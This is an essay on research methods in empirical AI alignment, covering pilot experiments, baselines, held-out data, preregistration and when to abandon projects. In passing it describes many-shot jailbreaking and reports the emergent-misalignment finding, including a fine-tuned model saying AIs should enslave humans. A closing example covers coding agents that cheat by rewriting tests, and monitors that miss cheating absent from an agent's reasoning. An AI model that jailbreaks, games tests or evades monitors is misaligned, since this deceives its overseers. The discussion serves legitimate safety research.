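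A careless pilot experiment could easily reach that level. When Rahtz repeated settings that had worked before, only one run in three succeeded. At that rate, a researcher who ran a single-run pilot would reject about two-thirds of good methods. With three runs, she would reject about 30%, provided that all three fit into the day and she continues if any of them works.

The calculation of time per success also assumes that another project of equal value is always available. If this is the only project she cares about, a 20% false-alarm rate reduces her chance of success by a fifth, so she may prefer a slower but more reliable pilot.

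Steinhardt says he makes up the probabilities in his examples, and in practice he sorts tasks into rough categories. He estimates times more accurately, with an average error of about 30% after practice, although some estimates are much further off. Rough numbers are enough for the invented project. The behaviour check would still go first if its chance of failure were only 4%, and the dataset would move ahead of the training method only if the dataset's chance of failure rose above 30%. When two parts are so close that a small error would reverse their order, the order makes little difference to the total time.

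He expects sorting tasks by failure rate to improve efficiency by a factor of two to three. In the invented project, switching from the pipeline order to the best order improves efficiency by a factor of 1.6, or 2.2 with the pilot added. The gain would be small in a project whose parts all take about the same time and are about equally likely to fail.

### Finding out without finishing

A pilot lets the researcher learn something about a part of the project without completing it. Steinhardt's basic pattern is to reduce the risk in every part as far as possible before building the whole.

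His example is a dataset that takes a lot of work to download, convert and combine with other sources. Training a model seems to require the finished dataset, and either the preparation or the training could fail. The researcher can first download a few thousand examples, read several by hand and calculate some summary statistics. If the data are unsuitable, she finds out before doing most of the work.

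A small sample usually reveals common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If 10% of a chatbot's answers contain a hidden guess, a researcher who reads 30 answers has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, her chance is 26%. If she reads 50 randomly chosen examples from a dataset and finds no errors, she can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 6%. So she shouldn't abandon a project about a rare but dangerous behaviour just because she didn't find it in 30 answers.

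Ceilings are useful when a system has several interacting components and one of them is difficult to build. In the earlier example of the chatbot that abandons right answers, an answer key was the cheating version of the judge, and a bad result was enough to rule out the plan.

A good result is less conclusive, because it doesn't show that anyone can build the judge. Steinhardt warns that cheating on a component can be counterproductive when that component is the main source of doubt. If the researcher already expects the chatbot to heed warnings but doubts that a model can recognise a bad objection, she should test the judge without the chatbot. She can write a quick prompt for the judge, give it 100 objections and compare its verdicts with the answer key.

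A ceiling estimate can also be too low. An answer key shows only that an objection is wrong, while a real judge could explain the mistake, and the explanation might persuade the chatbot when a bare warning doesn't. To give a true upper limit, the cheating version has to provide everything useful that the real component could. The researcher could do this by writing the explanations herself for a few dozen questions.

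Steinhardt values baselines as a check because complicated methods often do worse than simple ones. For de-risking, the best time to measure a baseline is before building anything, because one close to the best achievable performance can show within an afternoon that the project has too little room for improvement to be worth continuing.

Michael Bernstein, who teaches a Stanford course on how to do research, gives similar advice for any kind of component. In *Velocity in Research*, he tells students to separate the *core* of this week's question from the *periphery*, meaning everything they can fake, assume or simplify for now. One of his projects used an algorithm to learn over several rounds how a team should organise itself, such as whether it should have a leader. Nobody knew whether the algorithm would learn fast enough to be useful. To find out, the group ran it on simulated teams,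 using rough assumptions about how much each arrangement would help, instead of recruiting real teams and building the software. The algorithm settled on an answer quickly enough to justify a test with real people.

The simulation was a good test of speed but not of whether teams would benefit, because the group had assumed that they would.

### What does one failure show?

The sorting rule treats each part as something that either works or doesn't. qxcv, a commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, doubts that experiments on neural networks give such clear answers. qxcv thinks abstract ideas in deep learning are hard, perhaps impossible, to falsify, and that failing to get one idea to work teaches little that applies elsewhere. qxcv therefore recommends trying many distinct approaches to find one deep insight that does generalise, and finds Bernstein's advice on velocity easier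 to apply than Steinhardt's decision process.

Bernstein believes that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long period when nothing seems to work. Someone in a swamp makes little progress by definition, so he measures *velocity* instead, which is how much a researcher explores in a given time. He is delighted if she tries many creative ideas in a week, even if they all fail. Miranda (2026), who restates the idea, adds that the failures count only if she learns something from each one.

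Steinhardt agrees with qxcv about single failures, writing that someone who has tried a general approach once and failed may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. An approach with three steps, each of which can be done in ten ways, has 1,000 combinations. A researcher who can test each step separately needs at most 30 attempts. But if she gets no sign of success until all three are right, almost every attempt will fail, even when the idea is good.

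A failed attempt can be weak evidence that an idea is unworkable. If an idea has a 50% chance of being workable, and an attempt at a workable idea succeeds 10% of the time, one failure lowers the chance that the idea is workable only to 47%. If the attempts are independent, the chance is still 26% after ten failures.

Some tests give stronger evidence than others. Suppose a researcher can test the idea with a cheating component, and 95% of workable ideas pass the test while half of unworkable ones fail it. A failure would then lower the chance that the idea is workable from 50% to 9%. It would take about 22 ordinary failed attempts to lower it that far. Ceilings are therefore a partial answer to qxcv, because their results depend more on the idea itself than on any particular way of carrying it out. They help only when the researcher can find a component to cheat on, and a new training method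 may not have one.

Steinhardt and qxcv disagree about what to do after a failure. qxcv advises trying something different, while Steinhardt asks why the attempt failed, hoping to find a reason that applies to many other attempts. In mathematics, he can sometimes prove that such a reason exists. For a neural network, the explanation is often another uncertain hypothesis, so qxcv's approach may be quicker.

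The sorting rule can still help if "failure" means failing to get the part to work within a set time. In the invented project, 40% is best read as the chance of getting the training method to work within ten days. Running out of time doesn't show that the idea is false, but the researcher still has to decide what to do next. The researcher will also make many separate attempts in those ten days. Coolen, Wei and colleagues model this situation in *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*. In their model, every module of an R&D project has to succeed, but a module can contain several alternative attempts and only one has to work, so a single failed attempt needn't end the project.

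Bernstein's approach is also closer to Steinhardt's than qxcv's comparison suggests, because it pairs velocity with *vectoring*, which means choosing the project's biggest risk as the next question to work on. In *Vectoring in Research*, Bernstein has students list their assumptions, chart each one by importance and uncertainty, and begin with one that is both important and uncertain.

Bernstein's chart ignores how long each question takes to answer. On its own, it could lead the researcher in the invented project to start with the training method, which is the part most likely to fail and takes ten days to test. But he also requires a question that students can answer in about a week, so she would have to start with the one-day pilot. Running the pilot before the behaviour check takes 4.9 days on average, compared with 4.6 for the best order. His simpler method is only slightly slower here,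 and it doesn't require her to estimate any probabilities.

Perez, replying to qxcv, agreed that velocity helps but argued that language models improve so quickly that there are far more easy discoveries to make than in almost any other field, so a researcher should rarely be stuck. In his view, a researcher who is stuck has probably used up the easy discoveries on that problem and should look for others elsewhere. Bernstein warns students against switching projects for this reason, since they will get stuck on the next one too.

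They disagree partly about how much the project depends on one idea. If the researcher only wants the chatbot to admit when it is guessing, she can switch from a training method to a prompt and still reach her goal, but if she wants to know whether that particular training method is safe, she has to study it even if another topic is easier.

### Will it work, or will it matter?

In most of these examples, the main risk is that a method won't work, but a method can also work and still be useless. Steinhardt touches on this when he says that researchers are often asking how interesting a problem they can solve, not just whether they can solve a particular one. He doesn't think this changes his principles much, but the fastest route to a result may not be the best one, because some results are worth far more than others.

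Perez often builds a prototype before asking how important a project is. He sometimes works "top-down", starting with a problem and looking for an approach. At other times he works "bottom-up", following a promising technique or observation and working out its use during the project or afterwards. He once woke up with an idea for testing *situational awareness*, which includes whether a model can detect that it is being tested. He knew that people in the field cared about the subject, but he hadn't ranked it against others. He tried some questions on a few models and found something interesting.

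One of his reasons is that when an experiment takes a few messages or a couple of hours, he loses little time if the direction turns out to be unimportant. Another is that people find it hard to judge an idea in the abstract, because much of its value depends on the details. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and his reasons for thinking they matter, asks colleagues for comments, and uses those comments to decide whether to continue.

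One commenter objected strongly to this approach, saying that Perez starts from whatever seems quick and easy and pays attention to what other people are talking about. The commenter thought this should reliably produce publications but change very little, because someone else would probably have done similar work anyway. The alternative is to reason backwards from the final goal by asking what has to be true for an AI system to be safe, which of those things nobody knows how to achieve, and which experiment would help most.

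Perez guessed that part of the disagreement was about what limits alignment research. He believes many areas already have plenty of good ideas that nobody has tested, in which case quickly trying the popular ones is useful. More experiments on popular ideas would achieve little if the field lacks good ideas. Neither of them offered data on this, and it would be hard to collect because it requires knowing what would have happened without a given project.

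Perez cautions that a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for junior researchers, unless a mentor can give them a good direction or tell them whether theirs is well motivated. The approach suits quick experiments and periods just after a new generation of models appears, but is less suited to conceptual work and thoroughly explored areas. He has also become more interested in starting from the problem, because some safety problems, such as adversarial robustness (a model's ability to resist attempts to make it misbehave), need solutions before developers build more capable models.

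Within a single project, a researcher can treat importance as one more part that might fail. Suppose the researcher in the invented project could spend half a day describing her planned result to people who build chatbots, with a 30% chance that they would convince her it is useless to them. That is a failure rate of 0.6 per day, so the conversation should come after the behaviour check (1.00) and before the training method (0.06). Without the pilot, leaving the conversation until the end would raise the average time for each *useful* success from about 37 days to about 50.

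Perez's order therefore makes sense when a prototype is quick to build. A researcher who can build one in ten minutes should do so before asking for half a day of anyone's attention, especially since the prototype will make the conversation more informative. She should ask first if the prototype would take ten days.

A researcher can also do a quick test on her own by assuming that the whole project has succeeded, much as she would assume that one component works perfectly when estimating a ceiling. If she can't name anything that a developer or another researcher would do differently after seeing the best result she could hope for, running the experiments faster won't help.

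The calculation only partly answers the critic, though. It can help a researcher drop unimportant projects from her list, but the list may still lack important ones that she never considered because they had no easy first experiment.

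## When should exploration give way to testing a hypothesis?

At the start of a project, a researcher often doesn't know what its parts are, so she can't decide which to test first. She may have noticed something odd about a chatbot without knowing whether the cause is its training, her wording or chance. She therefore explores first, but she eventually has to switch to testing, because the results that suggested an idea are poor evidence that it is right.

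The guides place this switch differently, mainly because they divide a project by different things.

| Guide | Names of the phases | What separates them | Signal to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Ideation, exploration, understanding, distillation | What the researcher knows | She can write down a hypothesis and say what would count against it; later, the evidence has fairly well convinced her |
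| Perez | Exploratory, execution, writing | What the researcher spends her days on | Quick prototypes and colleagues' comments suggest that the direction is promising |
| Hughes and Perez | De-risk mode, extended project mode | How much engineering the work deserves | The idea looks feasible and now needs heavy computing or several people |

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez describes an exploratory phase of asking colleagues which problems matter, skimming papers and running prototypes that take a day or less. His execution phase doesn't require a stated hypothesis, so a researcher can spend months in it without one and still be exploring in Nanda's sense.

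According to Hughes and Perez, Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. He first tried out many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model obeying harmful requests, in a notebook of about 50 lines. Moving from a notebook to careful code often exposes bugs, because people run notebook cells out of order and lose track of what has changed.

Some projects need careful code from the first day. If a researcher wants to watch how an AI agent behaves in a simulated office, she has to build the simulation before she has any idea what to look for. She is then in extended project mode while still in the exploratory phase.

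Rewriting notebook code properly is a separate step from testing a hypothesis, though the two are easy to confuse, especially after a striking result. If a researcher runs the same prompts on the same questions in better code, she can only rule out bugs, because a result that came from a lucky choice of prompts or questions will appear again.

### The sign that exploration is over

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda writes that junior researchers often get stuck early in a project because they believe they are already in the understanding stage. They expect to have a clear goal, a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have none. Nanda thinks lacking these is normal, because most of the work of exploration is finding the right question. Once a researcher knows to ask, for example, where a model stores some piece of information, turning that question into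 a precise hypothesis is often easy.

His remedy is to run many reasonable experiments instead of looking for the right one, using a standard set of techniques and plotting the results in several ways. He suggests keeping a document of the most interesting results, which makes connections between them easier to spot. A researcher who hasn't learned anything recently should change what she is doing.

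Exploration can end when a researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would show it to be true or false. For example, she might suspect that a chatbot abandons right answers when a user objects because it is unsure of them. This hypothesis is ready to test only once she can say what would count against it. She could ask each question ten times without objecting and note how often the answer changes. If the chatbot gives way to objections just as often on questions it answered identically all ten times as on the others, uncertainty is probably not the explanation.

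Nanda warns researchers against leaving exploration as soon as they have one plausible idea, especially when some results remain unexplained. He thinks they should normally put most of their probability on explanations they haven't thought of yet.

How confident a result should make a researcher depends on how much belief she reserves for explanations she hasn't considered. Suppose a result has an 80% chance of occurring under her favourite explanation and a 20% chance under its rival. If she splits her belief evenly between the two, the result makes her 80% confident in the favourite. But if she starts with 20% on each and leaves 60% for explanations she hasn't considered, which she guesses would produce the result half the time, she ends up only 32% confident. In the second case, she may gain more from further exploration than from a careful test between her two explanations.

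He also considers it a mistake to be too sceptical during exploration. Believing something false for a few days does little harm if the researcher moves quickly and keeps trying to disprove it, and studying a single prompt closely is fine. Once testing starts, he wants numbers, or at least randomly chosen case studies, because it is easy to pick ones that support the hypothesis without noticing. He makes an exception for claims that something exists, since one genuine example is enough to establish them.

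Nanda expects researchers to go back and forth between exploring and testing. If a test shows that the hypothesis made no sense, the right response is to explore again.

### Why the same results can't do both jobs

While exploring, a researcher mostly wants to avoid missing a good idea, and she loses little by spending an afternoon on a bad one. Once she starts testing, she wants to avoid believing something false. If she reports the idea that looked best under the loose standards of exploration as though she had tested it, she will often be wrong.

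If her fix did nothing, the researcher in the opening example had a 71% chance of at least one false alarm across the 24 combinations. With 20 independent tests at the same 5% level, the chance is 64%.

Now suppose one in ten of her hunches is true. If she tests each hunch once, and the test detects 80% of the true ones, about 64% of the hunches that pass will be true. If she instead tries 20 variants of each hunch and passes the hunch when any variant works, at most 15% of the hunches that pass will be true, even if she never misses a real effect.

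The same problem makes real effects look larger than they are. Suppose a researcher tests 20 wordings of a request for dangerous information, each on 300 examples. If every wording gets past the model's safety training exactly 10% of the time, the measured success rates will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/300), or 1.7 percentage points. The highest of 20 such rates is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above 10%, so the best wording will appear to work about 13% of the time. She may then spend a week trying to explain a difference that is due to chance.

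With 100 wordings, the best would appear to reach between 14% and 15%. With 20 wordings and 1,000 examples each, it would appear to reach just under 12%. The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts and shrinks with the size of the test. It is also somewhat smaller if every wording is tested on the same 300 examples, because a batch of easy examples raises all the scores together.

Held-out data corrects the estimate. The researcher tests only the winning wording on 300 examples she didn't use to choose it. Its expected score is 10% again, because the luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over. Fresh data also reduces false alarms. If she repeats only the test that gave the most striking of her 20 results, her chance of a false alarm falls from 64% to about 3% (0.64 × 0.05).

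She could instead keep her original data and set a stricter threshold, accepting a result only if chance would produce it at most 0.25% of the time (5% divided by 20). That also brings the overall risk down to about 5%. But unlike using fresh data, this requires her to know how many tests she ran, and hardly anyone can count every question they dropped or scoring rule they changed during a month of exploring.

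### What held-out data can't correct

Machine learning has used a version of this method for decades. Researchers fit their models on one set of examples, compare them on a second and measure the winner on a third, which they are supposed to use only once. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes how this goes wrong in practice. Commonly, a researcher gets a disappointing final score, adjusts the model and measures it again on the same examples, which makes the third set part of her exploration. In the example above, five useless adjustments would raise the best apparent success rate from 10% to about 12%.

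Even if she uses the final set only once, how well her model seems to do can depend on the question she chooses. Hofman and two of his co-authors had earlier tried to predict how many times other people would share a social media post. With the same data and model, they could get close to 100% accuracy when predicting whether a post would reach at least ten shares, but explained only about 35% of the variation when predicting the number of shares. Few posts reach ten shares, so a model can be right nearly every time by always predicting that a post won't.

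Both results would hold up on fresh data, so a reader can't use held-out data to decide which one to believe. A researcher who tries both and publishes only the more impressive one has misled her readers without making any statistical error. To avoid this, she has to choose the question before she sees the answers, or report both results.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how the software around a model, its *scaffold*, affects the model's safety. It found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. One remedy it discusses is *specification curve analysis*, in which a researcher runs every reasonable version of the analysis and shows how the results vary.

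### How far do the guides ask for it?

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* doesn't mention held-out data or preregistration. Perez recommends small test sets only to save time. A researcher who uses the same 1,000 questions to choose each next step can't also use them to get an unbiased final score.

Hughes and Perez advise a researcher to use the same data split in every run so that she can reproduce her results. A fixed split does not stop her from looking at every part of the data.

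Nanda comes closest to requiring fresh data, though neither of his posts on the research process does so. He asks for numbers and randomly selected case studies, and tells researchers to look constantly for alternative explanations and to check the statistical robustness of each claim before writing it up. Selecting case studies at random stops a researcher from choosing flattering examples, but the researcher could still try 20 prompts and choose the one that did best by chance.

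This omission does little harm when effects are large. Near a 50% success rate, choosing the best of 20 prompts on 300 examples adds only about five points by chance. That could easily explain a five-point improvement, but only a small part of a drop in caving from 50% to 10%. So a researcher can estimate how much her search might have added and insist on held-out data when the effect isn't much larger.

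Interpretability researchers can also test a hypothesis with a different kind of experiment, because one hypothesis often has implications for several kinds. Nanda's ideal experiment confirms a prediction that wouldn't be obvious without the hypothesis. If a model stores a summary at one marker, overwriting the marker should damage the reply, and copying it into another conversation should predictably change the reply there. The second experiment provides new evidence even if it reuses old prompts. It may be better evidence than rerunning the first on a fresh sample, because two different experiments are less likely to share a flaw.

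### The evidence on preregistration

Some psychology journals publish *registered reports*, for which reviewers judge the question and method, and the journal agrees to publish before anyone has seen the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

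Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that registered reports suffer less from selective publication, inflated false positive rates, or both. But researchers chose their own format, and some may choose a registered report because they doubt the hypothesis. The format also combines a plan that the researcher can't quietly change with a promise to publish whatever happens. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) points out that editors could review papers without seeing the results even without preregistration. A researcher who writes her prediction in a dated file has no promise of publication, so there is little reason to expect an effect close to 52 points.

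Parts of machine learning also seem to report too many positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims (about 60 articles) relied on weak baselines. Preregistration would help here only if the plan named a strong baseline.

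Machine learning researchers have tried reviewing papers before the results exist. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, the *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) led to 23 published papers. The organisers then proposed a further round in which, according to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, reviewers would judge a paper's arguments and experimental design instead of comparing scores. The trials show that people in the field can work this way, but showing that it makes their results more reliable would require comparing these papers with similar ones that went through ordinary review.

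Hofman and colleagues studied how six PhD students used a preregistration form during a 90-minute task, which was to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Each student filled in the first part of the form before training a model, to fix the outcome, the data and the measure of success. The students filled in the second part before the final test, to record the model they had chosen and any changes to the plan.

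Several students had to be reminded to commit to one option, and the researchers suspected that without the form some would have tried two versions of the problem and kept whichever scored better. Afterwards, the researchers asked each student what they would do about a disappointing final score. Three said they would respect the plan, and the other three described going back to the test data, even though they had just been through a procedure designed to prevent that.

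One student had planned to fill in missing answers with the average and later decided that the most common answer would be better, but used the average because the session's rules required following the plan. Normally, researchers who use the form can change their plans as long as they report the change.

Five of the six students saw clear value in the procedure. But there was no comparison group, and six students from one university can only show what kinds of mistakes a form might catch.

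Experiments on language models raise a further difficulty, because a researcher can try dozens of prompts for almost nothing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a form on which the researcher reports how many versions of a prompt she tried and which models she used during development. She also has to state in advance how she will handle a model's refusals to answer. For example, if a chatbot refuses 20 of 100 questions and gives harmful answers to 16 of the rest, its rate of harm is 16% when she counts refusals as safe and 20% when she excludes them. If a second model scores the answers, she has to fix its exact version and instructions in advance too.

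*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to ensure that nobody could have seen the held-out evidence. The researchers first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models for two tasks, giving 308 combinations. On 25 March 2026 they registered a full plan, including which future models would qualify. They ran the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released after that date and used five later ones for follow-up.

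This design suits claims about language models in general, but not claims about one particular model. The researcher also has to wait for the next model to be released, and if it behaves differently, she has to work out whether the original finding was a fluke or the technology has changed.

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, which reports a preregistered study, describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

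### Would it slow the field down?

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argued for registered reports in natural language processing, the field that language models come from. They presented this as support for "slow science". Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied with a debate between two invented philosophers, the sceptical Socart and the more enthusiastic Zeny.

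Socart's main example is a study of a model trained on text in many languages. The researchers found that the model could apply what it learned in one language to another, most successfully between languages with similar structures. Socart doubts that they could have listed in advance the comparisons that turned out to matter. Zeny answers that researchers needn't preregister exploratory work, and that a researcher who does preregister may revise her plan.

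Socart then objects that a plan offers no protection if it changes too often. He also fears that reviewers will start to treat registration as a sign of quality, which would lead supervisors to steer students away from exploring. Zeny would welcome some bias in that direction.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of preregistration. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers approve the plan first, which could take longer than an entire project in a field where Perez wants an answer every morning. Writing a private note of the hypothesis, the measure and the number of examples takes an hour at most, and the confirmatory run may take one more night, but the researcher gets no outside criticism of the plan.

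Reviewers' criticism is most useful when an experiment is expensive. Zeny notes that larger models are making experiments more expensive, which strengthens the case for early review. If an experiment takes three minutes, the researcher might as well run it.

Socart also doubts that preregistration can prevent cheating, because a researcher can find a pattern in an existing dataset and then "predict" it. Zeny suggests registering before the data exist, but Socart replies that few papers in the field introduce new data. This is less of a problem for researchers who study chatbot behavior, because they can usually write several hundred new questions. They will still know a lot about the chatbot by then, so their predictions should include a size, such as a reduction of at least ten points, as well as a direction.

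Researchers can't know in advance which hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains, will work best. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests stating the range of settings to search, or the method for choosing among them, instead. A researcher can then tune freely and keep the final test fair, as long as she tunes on data not used in that test and puts equal effort into tuning the baseline.

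### A surprise that became a claim: emergent misalignment

A team discovered one of the best-known findings in recent alignment research by accident while testing something else. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the discovery, drawing on interviews with Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation.

The team wanted to know whether language models can describe their own behaviour. They had trained a model on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The model then described its approach as "bold", although the word "risk" never appeared in the examples. Next, they trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw but was not labelled as unsafe.

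When they asked the resulting model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15, which was what they were looking for. Then they asked it to rate its own alignment, and it answered 40.

A low self-rating is weak evidence, since a model that has learned to rate its code poorly may rate everything about itself poorly. Evans and his colleagues decided to explore it anyway. They asked the model for a napalm recipe, as the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley had suggested, and it refused. They then tried harmless questions. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the model answered that AIs should enslave humans, and when asked what to do about boredom, it suggested taking expired medication.

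The refusal shows the danger of fixing a test too early. If the team had tested only the prediction that "a misaligned model will give us the napalm recipe", they would have recorded a negative result. They found the effect through an easy second attempt of a kind nobody had planned.

By this point the researchers could state a falsifiable hypothesis, namely that training a model on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Several more mundane explanations were still possible, and the comparisons that followed addressed some of them.

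| Possible explanation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o gives such answers anyway | GPT-4o without the extra training | Almost no misaligned answers |
| The training merely removed the model's reluctance to do harm | Models trained not to refuse harmful requests | The code-trained models gave malicious answers to harmless questions much more often |
| The effect is peculiar to GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and open models | A lower rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo; none in GPT-4o mini unless the question asked for code; misaligned answers in open models too |
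| The effect is peculiar to code | A model trained on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 | Similar malicious answers |

The comparison with models trained not to refuse narrowed the possible explanations the most. Those models behaved less badly when asked about their wishes, but they should have behaved just as badly if the obvious explanation, that the researchers had broken the model's safety training, were right.

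The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected group of questions, but only 5.9% of the time on a larger group. The selected questions are useful for studying the behaviour because they produce it often, but the lower rate better reflects how often it occurs across a range of questions.

Other groups soon found the effect under different conditions, which is stronger confirmation than the original team could have got from a held-out set. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical or financial advice, and the models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the effect after several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before they answer (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

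It is therefore fairly certain that the effect exists, but less certain how to interpret it. In *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, researchers trained models on two datasets with nothing malicious in them. One expressed unusual aesthetic preferences, and the other a taste for toilet humour and the like. The researchers asked eight of Betley's questions 150 times each and had another model score the replies. Of the coherent replies, 5.9% counted as misaligned after the aesthetic training (54 of 918) and 4.5% after the toilet-humour training (47 of 1,039).

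The match with Betley's 5.9% is something of a coincidence, since he got that figure from a larger set of questions. But these rates are similar to the 4% that another group reported after training on insecure code. If harmless data can produce as much apparent misalignment as insecure code, then "the model learned malice from bad code" may be the wrong explanation, or the scoring may be counting merely strange replies as misaligned. Reading the 101 flagged replies would help decide between these possibilities and would take less than a day.

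*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a more thorough test. It argues that a single rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, all of which a researcher can adjust. Its test instead measures eight separate behaviours, compares each model with its state before the extra training, and includes harmless training data as a control. Across eight open models and 13 datasets, two models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in what they did wrong.

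They also checked an idea from the original exploration. Evans had suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable, because GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers than its smaller relatives. They found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability among the eight open models, but they trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so variation between runs could have obscured a modest one.

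## When should a project be stopped or changed?

The team that found emergent misalignment needed to ask only a few extra questions to see that something strange was happening. More often, researchers have to decide what to do next when their results are weak, which can happen because the idea is bad or because a good idea was badly carried out. The guides' advice conflicts on how long to keep trying.

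### Four rules

Nanda tells newcomers to interpretability to practise on very small projects first, then work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, he says they should spend an hour or two reviewing what they learned, and change projects unless the current one seems truly promising. He also treats five hours without learning anything new as a reason to try a different approach, and two days as a reason to seriously consider a different project.

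Yet Nanda warns that someone who switches all the time without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. He says different readers need opposite advice, because some can't leave a dead end while others never commit to anything, and he expects readers to know which kind they are.

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez calls it "totally fine and great" to switch projects once the current one reaches diminishing returns. He thinks researchers get tunnel vision about their direction, and that a few conversations with colleagues will usually turn up other exciting projects.

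Schulman thinks switching projects too often is a more common mistake than switching too rarely. A newer idea looks attractive to a researcher struggling with her current one, but its first results will probably disappoint her too. He suggests looking back over several months of work. Many small dead ends are normal, but most of the time should have gone into projects that produced something finished, such as a paper or a blog post. A researcher who spent much of that time on projects she left half-finished for newer ideas should make more effort to follow through. He also suggests spending perhaps one day a week on something unrelated to the main project, though he hadn't tried this himself.

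Before dropping an approach, Steinhardt wants an argument that it can't work. Losing motivation after a few failed attempts isn't enough. When he is pessimistic about an approach, he tries to prove that it is doomed, and if he fails, he often becomes more optimistic. He once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before realising that they all failed for the same reason, although he'd had the data to see this since the first couple of weeks.

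Each rule makes sense under its author's assumptions.

| Author | Supply of good problems | Researcher's experience | Length of a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Large enough to replace a dropped project | A newcomer, whose early choices are often poor | A good project shows promise within two weeks |
| Perez | Plentiful, because new models leave so much unexplored | Anyone with colleagues who can suggest the next project | Results arrive daily, so a slowdown is easy to see |
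| Schulman | New ideas are common, but most need sustained work | Someone developing a goal of their own | Months, with little to show until late |
| Steinhardt | Ideas run out before the time to test them | Someone able to work out why an attempt failed | Long enough for several attempts to share one flaw |

Newcomers may underestimate how many research ideas are available. *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* lists a feeling that ideas are scarce among the likely reasons new researchers wait so long to test theirs. Nanda adds that novices often become confident in a direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones. Both are reasons for a newcomer to set a deadline instead of relying on her own sense of whether a project is going well, though an experienced researcher has less need of one.

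### Three weeks of weak results

Suppose a researcher wants to catch AI coding agents that cheat, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes it. She shows an agent's written reasoning to a second model, the monitor, and asks it whether the agent cheated. She hopes to catch 90% of cheating. Her baseline, a search for suspicious phrases such as "skip the test", catches 54% of 300 known cases. The monitor catches 57% after one week, 58% after two and 58% after three, with the same rate of false alarms. If the two methods disagree on a fifth of the cases, the margin of error on the difference is about ±5 points, so the monitor may be no better than the phrase search.

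Under Nanda's rule for newcomers, she should have changed projects after the second week at the latest, because the project was not going very well. Perez would probably also let her switch if she had something better to work on, since a gain of one point in two weeks looks like diminishing returns. He also expects good collaborators to find out why a method fails, so she should at least have read the examples the monitor got wrong.

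How Schulman's rule applies depends on how often a researcher finishes projects. Someone about to leave a third project unfinished in four months should be suspicious of the wish to quit, but three weeks on a dead end is normal for a researcher who usually finishes what they start.

She can apply Steinhardt's rule that afternoon. The monitor missed 126 of the 300 cases. She picks 40 of the misses at random and reads the reasoning herself, knowing that the agent cheated. In 34 of them, she finds no trace of the cheating. This suggests that about 85% of the misses can't be detected from the reasoning, so even a perfect monitor would catch only about 64% of all cases. Allowing for the small sample, the maximum is somewhere between 61% and 70%, so further work on the prompt can't get her to 90%.

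She has ruled out monitors that read only the reasoning, but the monitor could also read the agent's edits to the code. The argument therefore identifies something to change, which a deadline wouldn't have done. If she had found no trace in only 6 of the 40, the ceiling would be about 94%, and she could learn from the other 34 what the monitor overlooks. She would then have good reason to continue, even with the same score of 58%. The ceiling is only an estimate, because a model might notice signs that she can't.

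An afternoon spent this way fits into the last day of a sprint, which removes much of the conflict between Nanda's advice and Steinhardt's. It works less well for a project such as a new training method, which may have no component to cheat on. In that case the researcher has to decide using rough odds.

### Comparing the odds

If a researcher has already spent three weeks on a project, those weeks should affect her decision about whether to stop or change it only through what she learned. The decision should depend on the chance of success per week from now on.

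Suppose a researcher thinks her project has a 15% chance of working with four more weeks, or 3.75% per week. A typical new project has a 30% chance of working in six weeks, plus one week to get started, or about 4.3% per week. She should switch, though the difference is small. If the new project needs its own data and code and takes three weeks to start, its rate falls to 3.3% and she should stay. She should also stay if the new project takes one week to start but has only a 20% chance of working because she chose it without a mentor, which gives 2.9%. Perez's advice therefore depends on a quick start and a good next project. Readers who lack either should switch less often than he does.

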